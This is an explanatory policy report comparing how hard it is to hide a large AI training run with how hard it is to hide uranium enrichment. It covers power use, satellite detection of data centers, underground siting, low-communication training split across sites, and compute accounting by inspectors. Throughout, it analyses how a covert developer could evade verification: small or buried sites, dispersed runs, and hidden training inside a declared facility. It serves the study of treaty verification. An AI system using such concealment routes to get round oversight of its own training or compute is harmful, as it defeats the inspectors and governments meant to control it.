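| Activity | Energy | Average power over a year | Average power over 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 P-2 centrifuges, one year | 1.75 GWh | 0.2 MW | n/a |
| Training run of 10^24 FLOP | 1 GWh | 0.1 MW | 0.4 MW |
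| Training run of 10^25 FLOP | 10 GWh | 1.1 MW | 4 MW |
| Training run of 10^26 FLOP | 97 GWh | 11 MW | 40 MW |
| Training run of 10^27 FLOP | 970 GWh | 110 MW | 400 MW |

A training run of 10^26 FLOP uses 55 times as much electricity as the centrifuge plant uses in a year. Gaseous diffusion, an older enrichment technology, would need about 12 GWh to produce a significant quantity of uranium, enough for one bomb, so the run uses as much electricity as enriching uranium for eight bombs by that method. But a run at the 10^24 FLOP ceiling that Scher and colleagues propose needs only about half as much electricity as the centrifuge plant uses in a year. A developer who broke that ceiling by a small margin would have no more trouble hiding the power use than a state with a small centrifuge plant.

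### What the electricity costs

Even for the larger run, electricity is a minor expense. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, an assumed price close to what American industry pays, 97 GWh costs about $7.8 million. Electricity for the centrifuge plant would cost about $140,000 a year.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that an AI data center typically costs $30 billion per gigawatt of total facility power, including the chips. A 40 MW site would therefore cost about $1.2 billion, and the electricity for the run would add less than 1%. If the developer paid three times the normal price for a less conspicuous supply, the extra $16 million would raise the total by just over 1%.

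The building and its cooling equipment are a much bigger part of the budget. In Epoch AI's cost model, construction, land and utility connections account for $12 billion of every $38 billion. If secrecy doubled those costs and left the rest unchanged, the total would rise by about 32%. Doubling is an arbitrary assumption, because nobody has published the cost of a data center built in secret.

A developer can also accept a slower run. Spreading the work over a year instead of 100 days cuts the power draw by nearly three-quarters and requires far fewer chips, so the site costs less, but the run finishes almost nine months later. Beyond some length, a single run is no longer worth continuing. The developer could also divide the load among several sites, which has other drawbacks. The penalty for concealing power use is therefore mostly delay and unusual construction.

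### What satellites can see

Large AI data centers are easy to recognize from above because they produce more heat than ordinary ventilation can remove and need cooling equipment outside. A liquid carries the heat from the chips to water, which flows to this equipment. Some sites use cooling towers, where part of the water evaporates. Others use air-cooled chillers, which work like refrigerators and blow the heat into the air.

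Epoch AI identifies data centers by three features that rarely occur together at a warehouse or factory:

- cooling units with fans, around the building or on its roof
- rows of backup generators, usually diesel
- a substation that connects the site to the grid

Construction is visible even earlier. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that most data centers take 18 to 30 months from concept to operation, and that satellites can follow the land clearing, foundations, steel frame and roof. In April 2025, the developer of a 100 MW data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that the steel structures were complete, but an image taken less than three weeks earlier showed unfinished foundations.

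Epoch AI also uses the cooling equipment to estimate how much power a site can use. It built a statistical model from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, which relates the size of a unit and its fans to the heat it can remove. The estimate then takes two steps:

Computing power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Total facility power = computing power × peak overhead ratio

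The first division is necessary because the cooling system also removes heat from lighting and power supplies. The peak overhead ratio is the capacity of the whole facility divided by that of its computers. Epoch AI sets it at 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for others unless it has better information.

At a Google data center in Omaha, Nebraska, analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. From this, Epoch AI's model estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly the figure implied by a permit document. In other cases with a reference value, the model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of that value. However, Epoch AI adjusted the model using some of the same reference data, so errors could be larger at new sites. More broadly, Epoch AI estimates that its figures for computing power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80%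 of the time. Estimates based on equipment specifications can be wrong by up to a factor of two, depending on how the operator runs the equipment.

Misidentifying cooling equipment can cause a larger error. Epoch AI once estimated 1.5 GW for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin because it mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. That figure was implausible for a building of that size, and the researchers corrected it.

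Epoch AI's method can produce a wide range. The Federation of American Scientists reports that it gave 200 to 500 MW for the first Colossus, which had a published capacity of 300 MW. The substations allowed a closer estimate. The local utility had published a capacity of 150 MW for one of them, and another was about the same size, which suggested a total of about 300 MW. The utility later confirmed that figure. The error in the wider range may not matter to an inspector, because any estimate between 200 and 500 MW is enough to show that an undeclared building deserves a visit.

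### Why smaller sites are harder to find

Measuring a known data center is much easier than discovering one. Epoch AI learns of sites from company announcements, news reports, social media and other databases, then studies them using permits and images. It found a group of Amazon data centers in Mississippi after reading that the company had built in Madison County. Researchers searched images of the county for cleared land and compared the buildings with an Amazon site in Indiana. A covert project would not announce its sites or post its permits online.

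Public researchers have nevertheless quickly become better at finding data centers. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reported that Epoch AI's map covered about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity in November 2025. A year later, Epoch AI put the figure at 45%, with a 90% range of 30% to 78%. Most of the sites are in the United States, where owners generally publish a lot of information.

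Epoch AI acknowledges that its map is missing many data centers below 100 MW, which could together hold a significant amount of computing power. This is partly because it studies the largest sites first, but smaller sites are also harder to recognize. According to the Federation of American Scientists, they can occupy existing buildings in cities or industrial areas, without the distinctive equipment around a large campus. The Federation considers ordinary satellite photographs poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch, and warns that even the largest buildings may look too generic to identify without other information.

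Both versions of the 10^26 FLOP run fall inside this gap. The Omaha towers each remove about 30 MW of heat, so two of them could cool the 40 MW version. Plenty of factories and hospitals have cooling equipment on their roofs. Some large data centers have even less visible cooling equipment. Amazon's standard design has no obvious fans outside and can hold tens of thousands of AI chips, although Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as racks use more power.

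Better thermal images could narrow the gap. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, can distinguish features as small as 3.5 meters. Each pixel in the images that revealed the Jinkouhe plant was 100 meters wide and covered the same area as about 800 HotSat-2 pixels. The Federation of American Scientists expects heat from walls, roofs, chillers and substations to be visible at HotSat-2's resolution, but researchers have not yet shown that this heat can be used to tell data centers from other industrial buildings.

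### Putting a data center underground

A developer could put the computers underground to hide them from satellites. If each rack uses 100 kW, 40 MW would power 400 racks, which would cover about 200 square meters of floor. Even with aisles and supporting equipment, the machine room could be fairly small.

A hidden data center would still have to release its heat. Epoch AI explains that cooling equipment needs contact with the atmosphere to release water vapor or hot air, and that AI data centers produce too much heat to blow it out through the sides of a building. Storing the heat underground is unrealistic, because the 97 GWh from the example would warm about 4 million tonnes of water, or almost 1,700 Olympic swimming pools, by 20 °C. A river or the sea could carry the heat away, which is one reason analysts have studied underwater data centers, but this restricts where the developer can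 build and warms the water.

Burial suits a centrifuge plant much better than an AI training site. The plant gives off 200 kW of heat, about as much as 100 household fan heaters, which ordinary ventilation can remove. Once the digging is over, burial hides almost everything a satellite might detect.

An underground data center also needs a lot of electricity. Power lines to a site with no apparent industry would attract attention, and grid records might show the demand. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that monitoring the grid requires the utility's cooperation, which a government hiding the project could refuse. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that a state might generate its own power, since the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to a few hundred megawatts. Few states have such reactors, and using one would make sense only for a project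 the government considered extremely important.

Koopmanschap and Barten list other signs of buried machinery that inspectors can look for: ground vibrations from compressors and fans, noise, and electromagnetic emissions. They consider these signs especially helpful where cameras cannot see anything. Searching for them works best once someone has identified a suspicious place.

### Whether ordinary data centers provide cover

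Epoch AI calls the popular comparison between AI development and the Manhattan Project "somewhat inapt" because the cooling systems at the largest sites are so conspicuous that an AI project of this scale would be much harder to keep secret. It adds that gigawatt-scale data centers involve thousands of construction workers from many organizations. The Abilene site had about 3,000 workers in July 2025 and occupies 875 acres.

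The Manhattan Project was conspicuous, however. K-25 employed 12,000 people in one enormous building, and Oak Ridge as a whole used about a quarter as much power as New Carlisle's computers can draw. Observation technology is part of what has changed since then. There were no satellites in 1945, and today anyone can buy a satellite image of a construction site. An open project on the scale of Oak Ridge would be at least as visible now as a large data center.

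Epoch AI's conclusion is sound for sites of around a gigawatt. It is weaker for a training run that needs 11 or 40 MW, because thousands of legitimate buildings use similar amounts of power. Data centers are now common, whereas in 1945 nobody could have passed off a giant diffusion plant as one of many ordinary factories.

The number of buildings an AI cluster could hide among depends on its power draw. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 MW, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 MW. The estimate for the larger sites is probably too low, because it misses some Chinese facilities and some that companies run for themselves, and many more have been built since. Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and cold-storage warehouses can also draw between 0.1 and 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten find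 nothing in a small AI cluster's power use that would distinguish it from these buildings from outside.

A centrifuge plant drawing 200 kW can therefore be hidden among tens of thousands of buildings. For the 10^26 FLOP run, even if it takes a year, the number is perhaps one or two thousand. A well-funded inspectorate could check that few known sites within a few years, though it would first need a complete list and permission to enter. Power is still a larger burden for AI than for enrichment at this scale, but a far smaller one than the gigawatt sites suggest.

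The largest AI supercomputers need more power each year, while a training run of a fixed size needs less energy. Pilz and colleagues found that the power needs of leading AI supercomputers doubled every year from 2019 to 2025, and that the leading system would need 9 GW by 2030 if the trend continued. Over the same period, these systems' computing performance per watt rose by a factor of 1.34 a year. At that rate, the energy for a 10^26 FLOP run would fall from 97 GWh to about 22 GWh in five years. Spread over a year, that is an average of 2.6 MW, well below the size at which data centers become scarce. A covert developer would benefit only if it could obtain the newer chips. If a treaty cut off its supply, it would have to keep using older, less efficient ones.

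## Splitting the work among several sites

A developer that cannot hide a 40 MW building might hope to hide ten 4 MW buildings instead, and a state could split up an enrichment plant in the same way. Splitting enrichment wastes very little, but splitting a training run wastes part of the computation because chips that train one model have to keep exchanging results.

### Why enrichment plants add up

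Separative work is proportional to the mass of uranium a plant handles, if the concentrations stay the same. Two plants of 2,500 SWU a year therefore produce as much together as one plant of 5,000, about one significant quantity a year.

The plants need no contact with each other while they run. They can also work in sequence, as at Oak Ridge in 1945, where Y-12 took partly enriched uranium from K-25 and enriched it further. Mixing uranium of different enrichment levels undoes part of the separation, but a careful operator can avoid that.

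The penalty for dividing a plant therefore comes from giving each site its own power supply, control room and gas-handling equipment, and from moving uranium between sites under guard. More sites also need more staff.

An example with invented figures shows why this penalty stays small. Suppose a small plant costs $20 million, including $4 million for support equipment that one large plant would need only once. Four small plants cost $80 million, while one plant of the same capacity costs $68 million, a multiplier of 1.18. Forty small plants cost $800 million instead of $644 million, a multiplier of 1.24. The multiplier never exceeds 1.25, however many plants the state builds.

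Plutonium production adds up in the same way. Two reactors that each produce 11 MW of heat together make as much plutonium as one that produces 22 MW. The second reactor needs its own shielding and cooling, but a single chemical plant can process the fuel from both.

### Why chips have to keep communicating

The usual way to train one model on many chips is data parallelism. Each group of chips holds a copy of the model and processes a different part of a batch of data. The groups then average the weight changes they computed and apply the same update to every copy before the next batch begins. Each exchange involves roughly as many numbers as the model has weights, and a long training run repeats it hundreds of thousands of times.

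Inside a data center, very fast cables carry this traffic. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates how long training would take over a typical home connection that uploads 60 megabits a second. For a model with 671 billion weights, each update would take about eight days. The run would need about 235,000 updates, so it would last 5,000 years.

A developer who splits a training run among several sites can build faster links between them or make the chips communicate less. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes two groups interested in splitting runs: large cloud companies that want to join clusters in different regions, and communities that want to pool their chips over the internet. The cloud companies can afford fast links, while the communities have to reduce the traffic.

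### Linking large data centers with fiber

Dedicated fiber removes most of the penalty for distance. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a hypothetical 10 GW training run across 23 sites in the eastern United States, each near a gas power plant with 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity. A 4,800 km fiber network would connect the sites.

Epoch AI tested the design on a model with 72 trillion weights, far larger than any whose details are public. Each batch would take about 5 seconds to process, so the sites would have to exchange their updates in under a quarter of a second to keep the delay below 5%. Distance is a minor obstacle, since light in the fiber would need only 24 milliseconds to cover the whole network. The volume of data is a bigger one, because each link would have to carry 6 petabits a second, 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic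 cable, to complete the exchange in about 220 milliseconds.

The network would cost an estimated $410 million: $290 million to lay the fiber and $120 million for switches. That is less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers, excluding chips. A training run that took 100 days at one site would take at most 105 days if split among 23 sites.

Companies already do this on a smaller scale. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia tested training a model with 340 billion weights across two data centers 1,000 km apart, and reports elsewhere that Google DeepMind has trained models across several campuses. According to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, the semiconductor analyst Dylan Patel said that Microsoft had signed deals worth more than $10 billion with fiber companies to connect its data centers. These companies want more power than one location can supply. Splitting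 a run is part of their open programs, so its cost to them should not count as a concealment penalty.

A covert developer could not simply copy the 23-site design, because building it would require permits to lay thousands of kilometers of cable, mostly along highways, and even the smallest site would draw 300 MW. The very low penalty that Epoch AI calculates applies to a few large, well-connected sites, which are also the easiest to find.

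### Training separately and averaging the results

Smaller sites with ordinary connections need a method that involves much less communication. The best-known family of methods is DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, describe how it works:

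1. Every site starts with an identical copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own share of the data for a fixed number of steps, without contacting the others. Most of their experiments used 30 steps.
3. Each site calculates how far its weights have moved since the last exchange.
4. The sites average these changes.
5. The average serves as one large training step for the shared model. This step also carries over some of the direction of earlier rounds, a technique known as momentum.
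6. Every site replaces its copy with the updated shared model, and the cycle repeats.

If θ is the last shared model, M is the number of copies, and θ₁ to θ_M are the copies after their separate training, then the average in step 4 is

Δ = [(θ − θ₁) + (θ − θ₂) + … + (θ − θ_M)] / M

With 30 steps between exchanges, the total traffic falls by a factor of 30. Charles and colleagues used simulations to estimate the connection speed needed to train a model with 405 billion weights while keeping its chips computing at least half the time. Ordinary training would need 126.5 gigabits a second, while DiLoCo would need 2 gigabits a second with 100 steps between exchanges and 0.7 with 300.

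### What the averaging costs

Averaging loses some of the work because the copies drift apart. Each copy learns from different data, so its weights move in a slightly different direction, and opposing changes partly cancel in the average. The copies drift further when the gap between exchanges is longer. With more copies, each one also works on a smaller part of every batch, which makes its steps less accurate.

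Charles and colleagues measured this by training models of different sizes with ordinary methods and with DiLoCo, keeping the amount of training data the same. They compared the models' loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. The table shows how much higher or lower the loss was with DiLoCo.

| Weights in the model | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 million | +0.5% | +1.5% | +3.1% |
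| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 4 billion | −0.18% | +0.18% | not tested |
| 10 billion | −0.19% | +0.29% | not tested |

Using more copies raised the loss at every model size, though generally by less in larger models. Of the gaps tested between exchanges, which ranged from 1 to 300 steps, exchanging after every step worked worst. Beyond that, loss rose with the length of the gap, but more slowly in larger models. The reason for this pattern is less clear. One possible reason is that a model with more weights has more room to fit what the different copies learn without conflict, so less cancels out when the copies are averaged.

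These small percentage differences in loss correspond to large differences in compute. In the ordinary runs, loss fell roughly in proportion to N^−0.095, where N is the number of weights. Training data grew in proportion to N, so compute grew in proportion to N². On that basis, reducing the loss by 1% takes about 23% more compute. At 90 million weights, the runs with eight copies used about 1.9 times as much compute as an ordinary run would need to reach the same loss. The ratio was about 1.4 at 550 million weights and 1.25 at 2.4 billion.

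Even this slightly understates the penalty. DiLoCo with a single copy, which involves no dispersal, did better than ordinary training in nearly every test because the large averaging step is itself useful. An open developer could use that improvement too. Training the 2.4-billion-weight model with eight copies took about 1.35 times as much compute as training it with one. Epoch AI, drawing on the same paper, estimates that going from one site to eight multiplies the compute needed by about 1.5.

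It is unclear whether the penalty keeps shrinking as models grow. The formulas that Charles and colleagues fitted to their smaller models imply that four copies should beat ordinary training at 10 billion weights. In the test, four copies did 0.29% worse, a wider gap than at 4 billion. The researchers tuned the settings for these two largest models less thoroughly, which may explain the result. But leading models are many times larger than 10 billion weights, so any claim that their penalty would vanish relies on a trend that did not continue from 4 billion to 10 billion.

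### What developers have trained this way

The largest well-documented training run over the internet produced Covenant-72B, a model with 72.7 billion weights. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) report in *Covenant-72B* that they trained it on about 1.1 trillion tokens, which implies about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. Anyone with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips could join. At least 70 participants contributed at some point, and an average of 16.9 contributed to each update.

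The participants trained separately for 20 minutes, then spent about 70 seconds exchanging heavily compressed updates, so their chips were computing 94.5% of the time. An earlier run over the internet, INTELLECT-1, reached 82.1% with a model one-seventh the size. These percentages account for time lost to waiting but not for work lost in averaging, so 94.5% is not the run's overall efficiency.

Lidin and colleagues compared Covenant-72B with models trained in ordinary data centers. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, while Meta's Llama 2 70B scored 65.6%. On HellaSwag, which asks a model to choose the most plausible continuation of a passage, Covenant-72B scored 80.6% and Llama 2 scored 84.3%. Llama 2 used about 1.75 times as much compute, but Covenant-72B may have needed less partly because its methods were newer. Since Llama 2's release in 2023, developers have learned to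 get more from the same compute, in part by choosing better data. The researchers acknowledge that the data and training methods differed. To measure the penalty from dispersed training, someone would have to train the same model on the same data in one place.

Google's more recent work provides a fairer comparison on smaller models. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) divided the chips into eight groups that did not have to wait for each other. A central program collected updates from whichever groups were ready. A model with 5 billion weights scored an average of 69.8 on text benchmarks, against 70.1 for ordinary training on the same data. Models of up to 9 billion weights gave similar results.

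The main purpose of this method is to cope with broken hardware. In ordinary training, one failed chip can stop the whole run. Douillard and colleagues simulated 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, so that one broke about every 26 seconds. An ordinary system that could remove the failed hardware and continue spent 58% of its time on useful work, while the system with eight groups spent 88%. At that scale, the benefits of dividing a run can outweigh the drawbacks, which gives companies with nothing to hide another reason to do it. However, the failures were simulated, and the real experiments used only thousands of chips.

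The table compares these runs with leading models. The figures for the first three are calculated from the number of weights and tokens, and those for GPT-5 and Grok 4 are Epoch AI's estimates.

| Run | Training compute (FLOP) | Relative to Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 5 billion weights | 3 × 10^22 | 0.06 |
| INTELLECT-1 | 6 × 10^22 | 0.13 |
| Covenant-72B | 4.8 × 10^23 | 1 |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 140 |
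| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 1,000 |
| Epoch AI's 23-site design (hypothetical) | 5 × 10^28 | 100,000 |

Grok 4 was the largest known training run when Epoch AI published its studies in late 2025, and newer models may well have used more compute. Covenant-72B is also below the 10^24 FLOP ceiling that Scher and colleagues propose, but their treaty would still have required it to be approved and monitored.

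The compute used to train models over the internet has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with about fivefold for leading models. Epoch AI calculates that internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends continued, but doubts that they will. It considers much larger internet runs technically feasible, but expects volunteer networks to struggle to gather enough chips. At its peak, Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could have completed a run of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days.

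Epoch AI's doubts about volunteer networks are weak evidence that a state could not carry out a large dispersed run, because a government that already owned the chips would not have to recruit volunteers. Its success would depend instead on how many chips it could obtain without inspectors recording them, and it would need more chips for a dispersed run than for one at a single site.

### How many chips a divided run needs

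The number of chips follows from the size of the run, the time available and the efficiency:

Chips needed = FLOP ÷ (useful FLOP per second per chip × time in seconds × efficiency)

Efficiency here means the progress that chips make when dispersed among several sites, as a fraction of what the same chips would make at a single site. It accounts for both the time lost to waiting and the work lost in averaging. To finish on the same date as a single-site run, the developer needs 1.25 times as many chips at an efficiency of 0.8 and 3.3 times as many at 0.3.

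The example below divides the earlier 10^26 FLOP run, which took 100 days on H100s at a single site. The assumptions about each chip are the same. At an efficiency of 0.8, the calculation is

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 8.64 × 10^6 × 0.8) ≈ 36,000 chips

The numbers of sites in the table are illustrative. Chip costs use the H100's launch price.

| | One site | 4 sites, efficiency 0.8 | 100 sites, efficiency 0.3 |
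|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 29,000 | 36,000 | 96,000 |
| Total power | 40 MW | 51 MW | 135 MW |
| Power per site | 40 MW | 13 MW | 1.4 MW |
| Total energy | 97 GWh | 122 GWh | 324 GWh |
| Cost of chips | $1.0 billion | $1.2 billion | $3.3 billion |

Splitting the work among 100 sites makes the power use easier to hide, because each site draws only about a thirtieth as much power as the single site. The whole program uses more than three times as much energy, though, and the extra electricity would cost about $18 million at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Dispersal also makes the purchases harder to hide, because the developer would have to acquire 67,000 extra chips, costing $2.3 billion, without inspectors noticing.

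With only the original 29,000 chips, the run would take 125 days at an efficiency of 0.8 and 333 days at 0.3. The energy use would be the same as with more chips.

Some of the work of developing a modern model is easier to split among sites. After the initial training on text, developers have the model attempt many problems and adjust its weights according to which attempts succeed. Separate sites can generate these attempts with relatively little communication. In INTELLECT-2, a training run of this kind conducted over the internet, generating attempts took four times as much compute as adjusting the weights. If half of a project's compute went to work that can be split without loss and the other half ran at an efficiency of 0.3, the project would need about 2.2 times as many chips as at a single site, instead of the 3.3 times it would need if all the work ran at 0.3.

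### Why the multiplier depends on scale

Suppose a state can hide enrichment plants only up to a certain size. If it wants ten times as much enriched uranium, it needs ten times as many plants, and each kilogram costs about the same. So a cost multiplier estimated from a small program is roughly right for a large one.

The same reasoning fails for training, because adding sites makes all of them less efficient. Epoch AI gives a rough idea of how fast this happens. If every eightfold increase in the number of sites costs a factor of 1.5 in compute, then a run across n sites needs

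1.5^(log₈ n) ≈ n^0.195

times as much compute as a run at one site. For 10,000 sites, that is about six times as much. Under this rule, a developer that wants a run ten times larger, with sites of the same size and the same deadline, needs about 17 times as many chips.

This is a long extrapolation, because Charles and colleagues tested no more than eight copies. A larger run would also normally train a larger model, which might lose less from being split. Slow connections raise the cost. In Rahman's model, training dispersed over ordinary internet connections costs about three times as much as centralized training at 10^25 FLOP, and the penalty rises more steeply above that.

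No single multiplier fits such a wide range of results. A few large sites with dedicated fiber might lose 5%, while thousands of small sites might need several times as much compute. The penalty depends on the size of the run relative to the largest site the developer can hide, so inspectors can influence it. By the same rough rule, if inspectors became able to find sites one-tenth as large, a developer that stayed below the new limit would need about 75% more chips for the same run. Better detection would raise the cost of enrichment much less, because small plants lose almost nothing by working separately.

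## Hidden work inside declared facilities

A state or developer can also do forbidden work at a site that inspectors already know about. An enrichment plant that makes reactor fuel has the machines to make weapons uranium, and a data center that serves customers has the chips to train a forbidden model. Because the site is already declared, the owner does not have to explain the building, its electricity or its staff. Inspectors have decades of experience catching this kind of misuse at enrichment plants, where they can track the uranium, but computation leaves them much less to track.

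### How inspectors check an enrichment plant

The operator of a declared plant has to keep an account of all its uranium. For each accounting period, inspectors work out whether any is missing:

Material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The answer should be close to zero, but it is rarely exactly zero because every measurement has some error.

Uranium enters and leaves a centrifuge plant in steel cylinders, which inspectors can weigh to within about 1 to 5 kg, according to Boyer's 2014 slides. A full product cylinder holds roughly 2.3 tonnes of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges process. At 4% enrichment, it would contain about 61 kg of uranium-235. Measuring enrichment from outside the cylinder leaves an uncertainty of 5 to 25%, or 3 to 15 kg of uranium-235. Laboratory analysis of a sample reduces this to 0.1 to 0.5%, or at most 0.3 kg.

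Laboratory analysis is too slow and expensive to use on every cylinder. According to Baker, inspectors quickly measure many containers to find any that are missing a lot of material, then precisely measure a random sample to detect small amounts missing from many containers. If an operator had tampered with one cylinder in ten, a random sample of 22 would include at least one tampered cylinder about 90% of the time. The IAEA aims for a 90 to 95% chance of detecting diversion of the most sensitive material.

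Seals and cameras save inspectors from recounting stored nuclear material. Inspectors put tamper-indicating seals on the containers and install their own cameras. If neither shows that anyone has touched the material since the last count, that count is still valid.

Inspectors also wipe surfaces with a cloth and have a laboratory check the cloth for uranium particles. A plant that has made only reactor fuel should have no highly enriched particles. But finding some does not prove misuse. In 2003, swipe samples from Iran contained highly enriched particles that Iran had not declared. Iran attributed them to secondhand parts from abroad, and the IAEA later found that the evidence mostly supported this explanation.

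The timing of visits also matters. Boyer describes a full inventory once a year and up to 11 monthly visits in between. Operators hold incoming and outgoing cylinders for inspectors to check. At plants with a capacity below 1 million SWU a year, inspectors also make 4 to 12 unannounced visits a year to the centrifuge halls, and the operator has two hours to let them in.

### Three ways to misuse the plant

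Inspectors plan for three scenarios, which Boyer lists:

1. The operator enriches uranium to a higher level than it declared, possibly to weapons grade.
2. The operator removes some of the declared uranium.
3. The operator brings in undeclared uranium and enriches it to an ordinary level, without recording either the feed or the product.

The IAEA's goal is to detect one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within a month. For less enriched uranium, a significant quantity is 75 kg of uranium-235, and the goal is to detect it within a year.

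Enrichment measurements and swipe samples can reveal over-enrichment, and the material balance can reveal missing uranium. Undeclared feed is harder to detect because the accounts still balance and the enrichment level looks normal. Boyer described this in 2014 as a gap that safeguards needed to close. But someone has to move heavy cylinders in and out of the plant, which a camera might record or an unannounced inspector might see.

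An operator who removes uranium, or enriches it without recording it, would still need a secret plant to enrich it enough for a bomb. Over-enrichment is the only one of the three scenarios that avoids a secret plant, and it leaves the clearest physical evidence.

Safeguards push a state that wants to avoid detection toward building a second plant. Building a second plant is probably the largest penalty of hiding for a state with a declared one, because it leads to so many of the others. The state has to obtain more centrifuges, power and staff without attracting attention, while its existing centrifuges keep making reactor fuel. Iran had already declared its plant at Natanz when it built a smaller one inside a mountain at Fordow, which it disclosed only in September 2009. Iraq had also relied on secret facilities.

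If Kemp's lowest estimate of $20 million for a small centrifuge plant is right, the second plant might not cost much. Most of the penalty would then be the years it takes to build and the risk of being caught.

### Why a data center leaves less to find

Neither training a forbidden model nor answering customers' questions leaves a physical trace on the chips. The finished model and the records of its training are files the owner controls.

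Power meters can show that the chips were busy. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that power use may also help distinguish training from inference, but is too coarse a measure to tell permitted training from forbidden training. A company that openly trains models all year would have an innocent explanation for power use that looks like training.

The closest nuclear equivalent to a hidden training run is the undeclared-feed scenario, in which an operator does unrecorded work that looks normal. But the training run does not require anyone to bring physical material into the site, because the data can arrive over the same cables that the site uses for its ordinary business.

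A developer with a declared data center may therefore be able to avoid building a second one. The 10^26 FLOP run in the earlier example needs about 69 million chip-hours, which would cost about $139 million at $2 an hour, a typical rental price for an H100. Training the model openly would take the same computing time, so hiding the run adds almost nothing to its cost. Building a separate 40 MW site would cost about $1.2 billion, and the developer would also have to find 29,000 chips that were not in any registry. It would still own the site after the run, so not all of that money would be lost.

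### Balancing the books in chip-hours

These savings depend on nobody checking what the declared data center does. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, whose lead author is Baker, sets out how inspectors might check. It starts from two questions that the IAEA asks about a state's declarations: whether they are correct and whether they are complete. It divides them into four checks:

- The owner describes its declared computing work accurately.
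- The declared work follows the rules.
- Known data centers are not doing any other large-scale work.
- There are no hidden data centers or large hidden collections of chips.

A cheater will choose the check that is easiest to evade, so a strong search for hidden sites achieves little if inspectors cannot tell what the known ones are used for.

Compute accounting is the main technical method for ruling out other work at known sites. It resembles a material balance, with chip-hours instead of kilograms:

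1. Inspectors measure how many hours the chips were active, for example with an electricity meter for each server.
2. The owner declares what it ran, and inspectors calculate how many operations that work required.
3. Inspectors rerun random parts of the declared work on computers that both sides trust. If the results match, the owner probably did the work it described.
4. Inspectors convert the declared operations into chip-hours and subtract them from the measured total.

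In the simplest version, the last step is

Unexplained chip-hours = active chip-hours − declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × efficiency)

Efficiency here is the share of a chip's theoretical speed that a well-run job of this kind can achieve. Suppose 10,000 H100s are active for 100 days, or 24 million chip-hours, and the owner declares a training run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP. If inspectors assume an efficiency of 40%, the declared run accounts for 20.8 million chip-hours and leaves 3.2 million, or 13%, unexplained.

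The result depends heavily on the assumed efficiency. At 35%, the same run accounts for 23.8 million chip-hours, almost all of the total. At 50%, it accounts for only 16.7 million, leaving nearly a third unexplained. Inspectors could miss a hidden run if they assume too low an efficiency, or accuse an honest company with slow software if they assume too high a one. Actual efficiency ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the hardware and the type of work. Inspectors could narrow the range by studying similar jobs or by helping companies run their chips more efficiently.

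Another version of compute accounting estimates the number of operations from the chips' power use. That relationship is also complicated, because it depends on the type of calculation, the cooling and the weather. When Meta trained Llama 3, the training speed varied by 1 to 2% with the time of day. A third version compares power use over time with the pattern that the declared work should produce.

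Rerunning the work can give a different result even when the owner is honest, because many chips add numbers in a slightly different order each time, which affects rounding. This can be solved on some hardware. For example, Google DeepMind trained its first Gemini model on a system that gave exactly repeatable results.

Some parts of this system already existed when the study appeared in July 2025, but nobody had assembled them or tested the whole against a determined state.

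| Part of the system | Status in July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Counting chip-hours | Cloud companies already bill this way; inspectors would need meters that the owner could not alter |
| Counting declared operations | Formulas and measuring software exist |
| Rerunning samples | Researchers have published methods; inspectors need better tests for false records |
| Estimating efficiency | Rough estimates exist; precise models need development |
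| Computers that both sides trust | Still to be built |
| Security features inside AI chips | Some are on sale; researchers have often broken similar features |

Security features inside the chips are potentially the most precise method, according to the study, because the chips themselves could record which model and data they processed. In a pilot with the AI developer Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined, Britain's AI Security Institute used one such feature to test a model confidentially. But current versions probably could not withstand an attack by a state, according to the study. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would also cost $120 billion, 800 times the IAEA's 2022 verification budget of about $150 million. Meters and other external devices would avoid replacing the chips, but inspectors might need one for every chip to get precise results.

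The study also proposes whistleblower programs, staff interviews and intelligence work, which would be ready sooner because they need little new technology.

### Which nuclear lessons carry over

Baker's 2023 study reaches a cautiously optimistic conclusion about AI treaties. It finds no known major failures in the strongest widely used systems for preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, limiting American and Russian arsenals, or banning nuclear tests. But there were few known attempts at serious cheating under these systems, so their record is not a very demanding test.

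Baker concludes that, with enough preparation, the main difficulties of verifying AI training would be no worse than those that governments managed in nuclear arms control. He draws three practical lessons:

- Governments can accept intrusive inspections if the methods protect their secrets. The United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.
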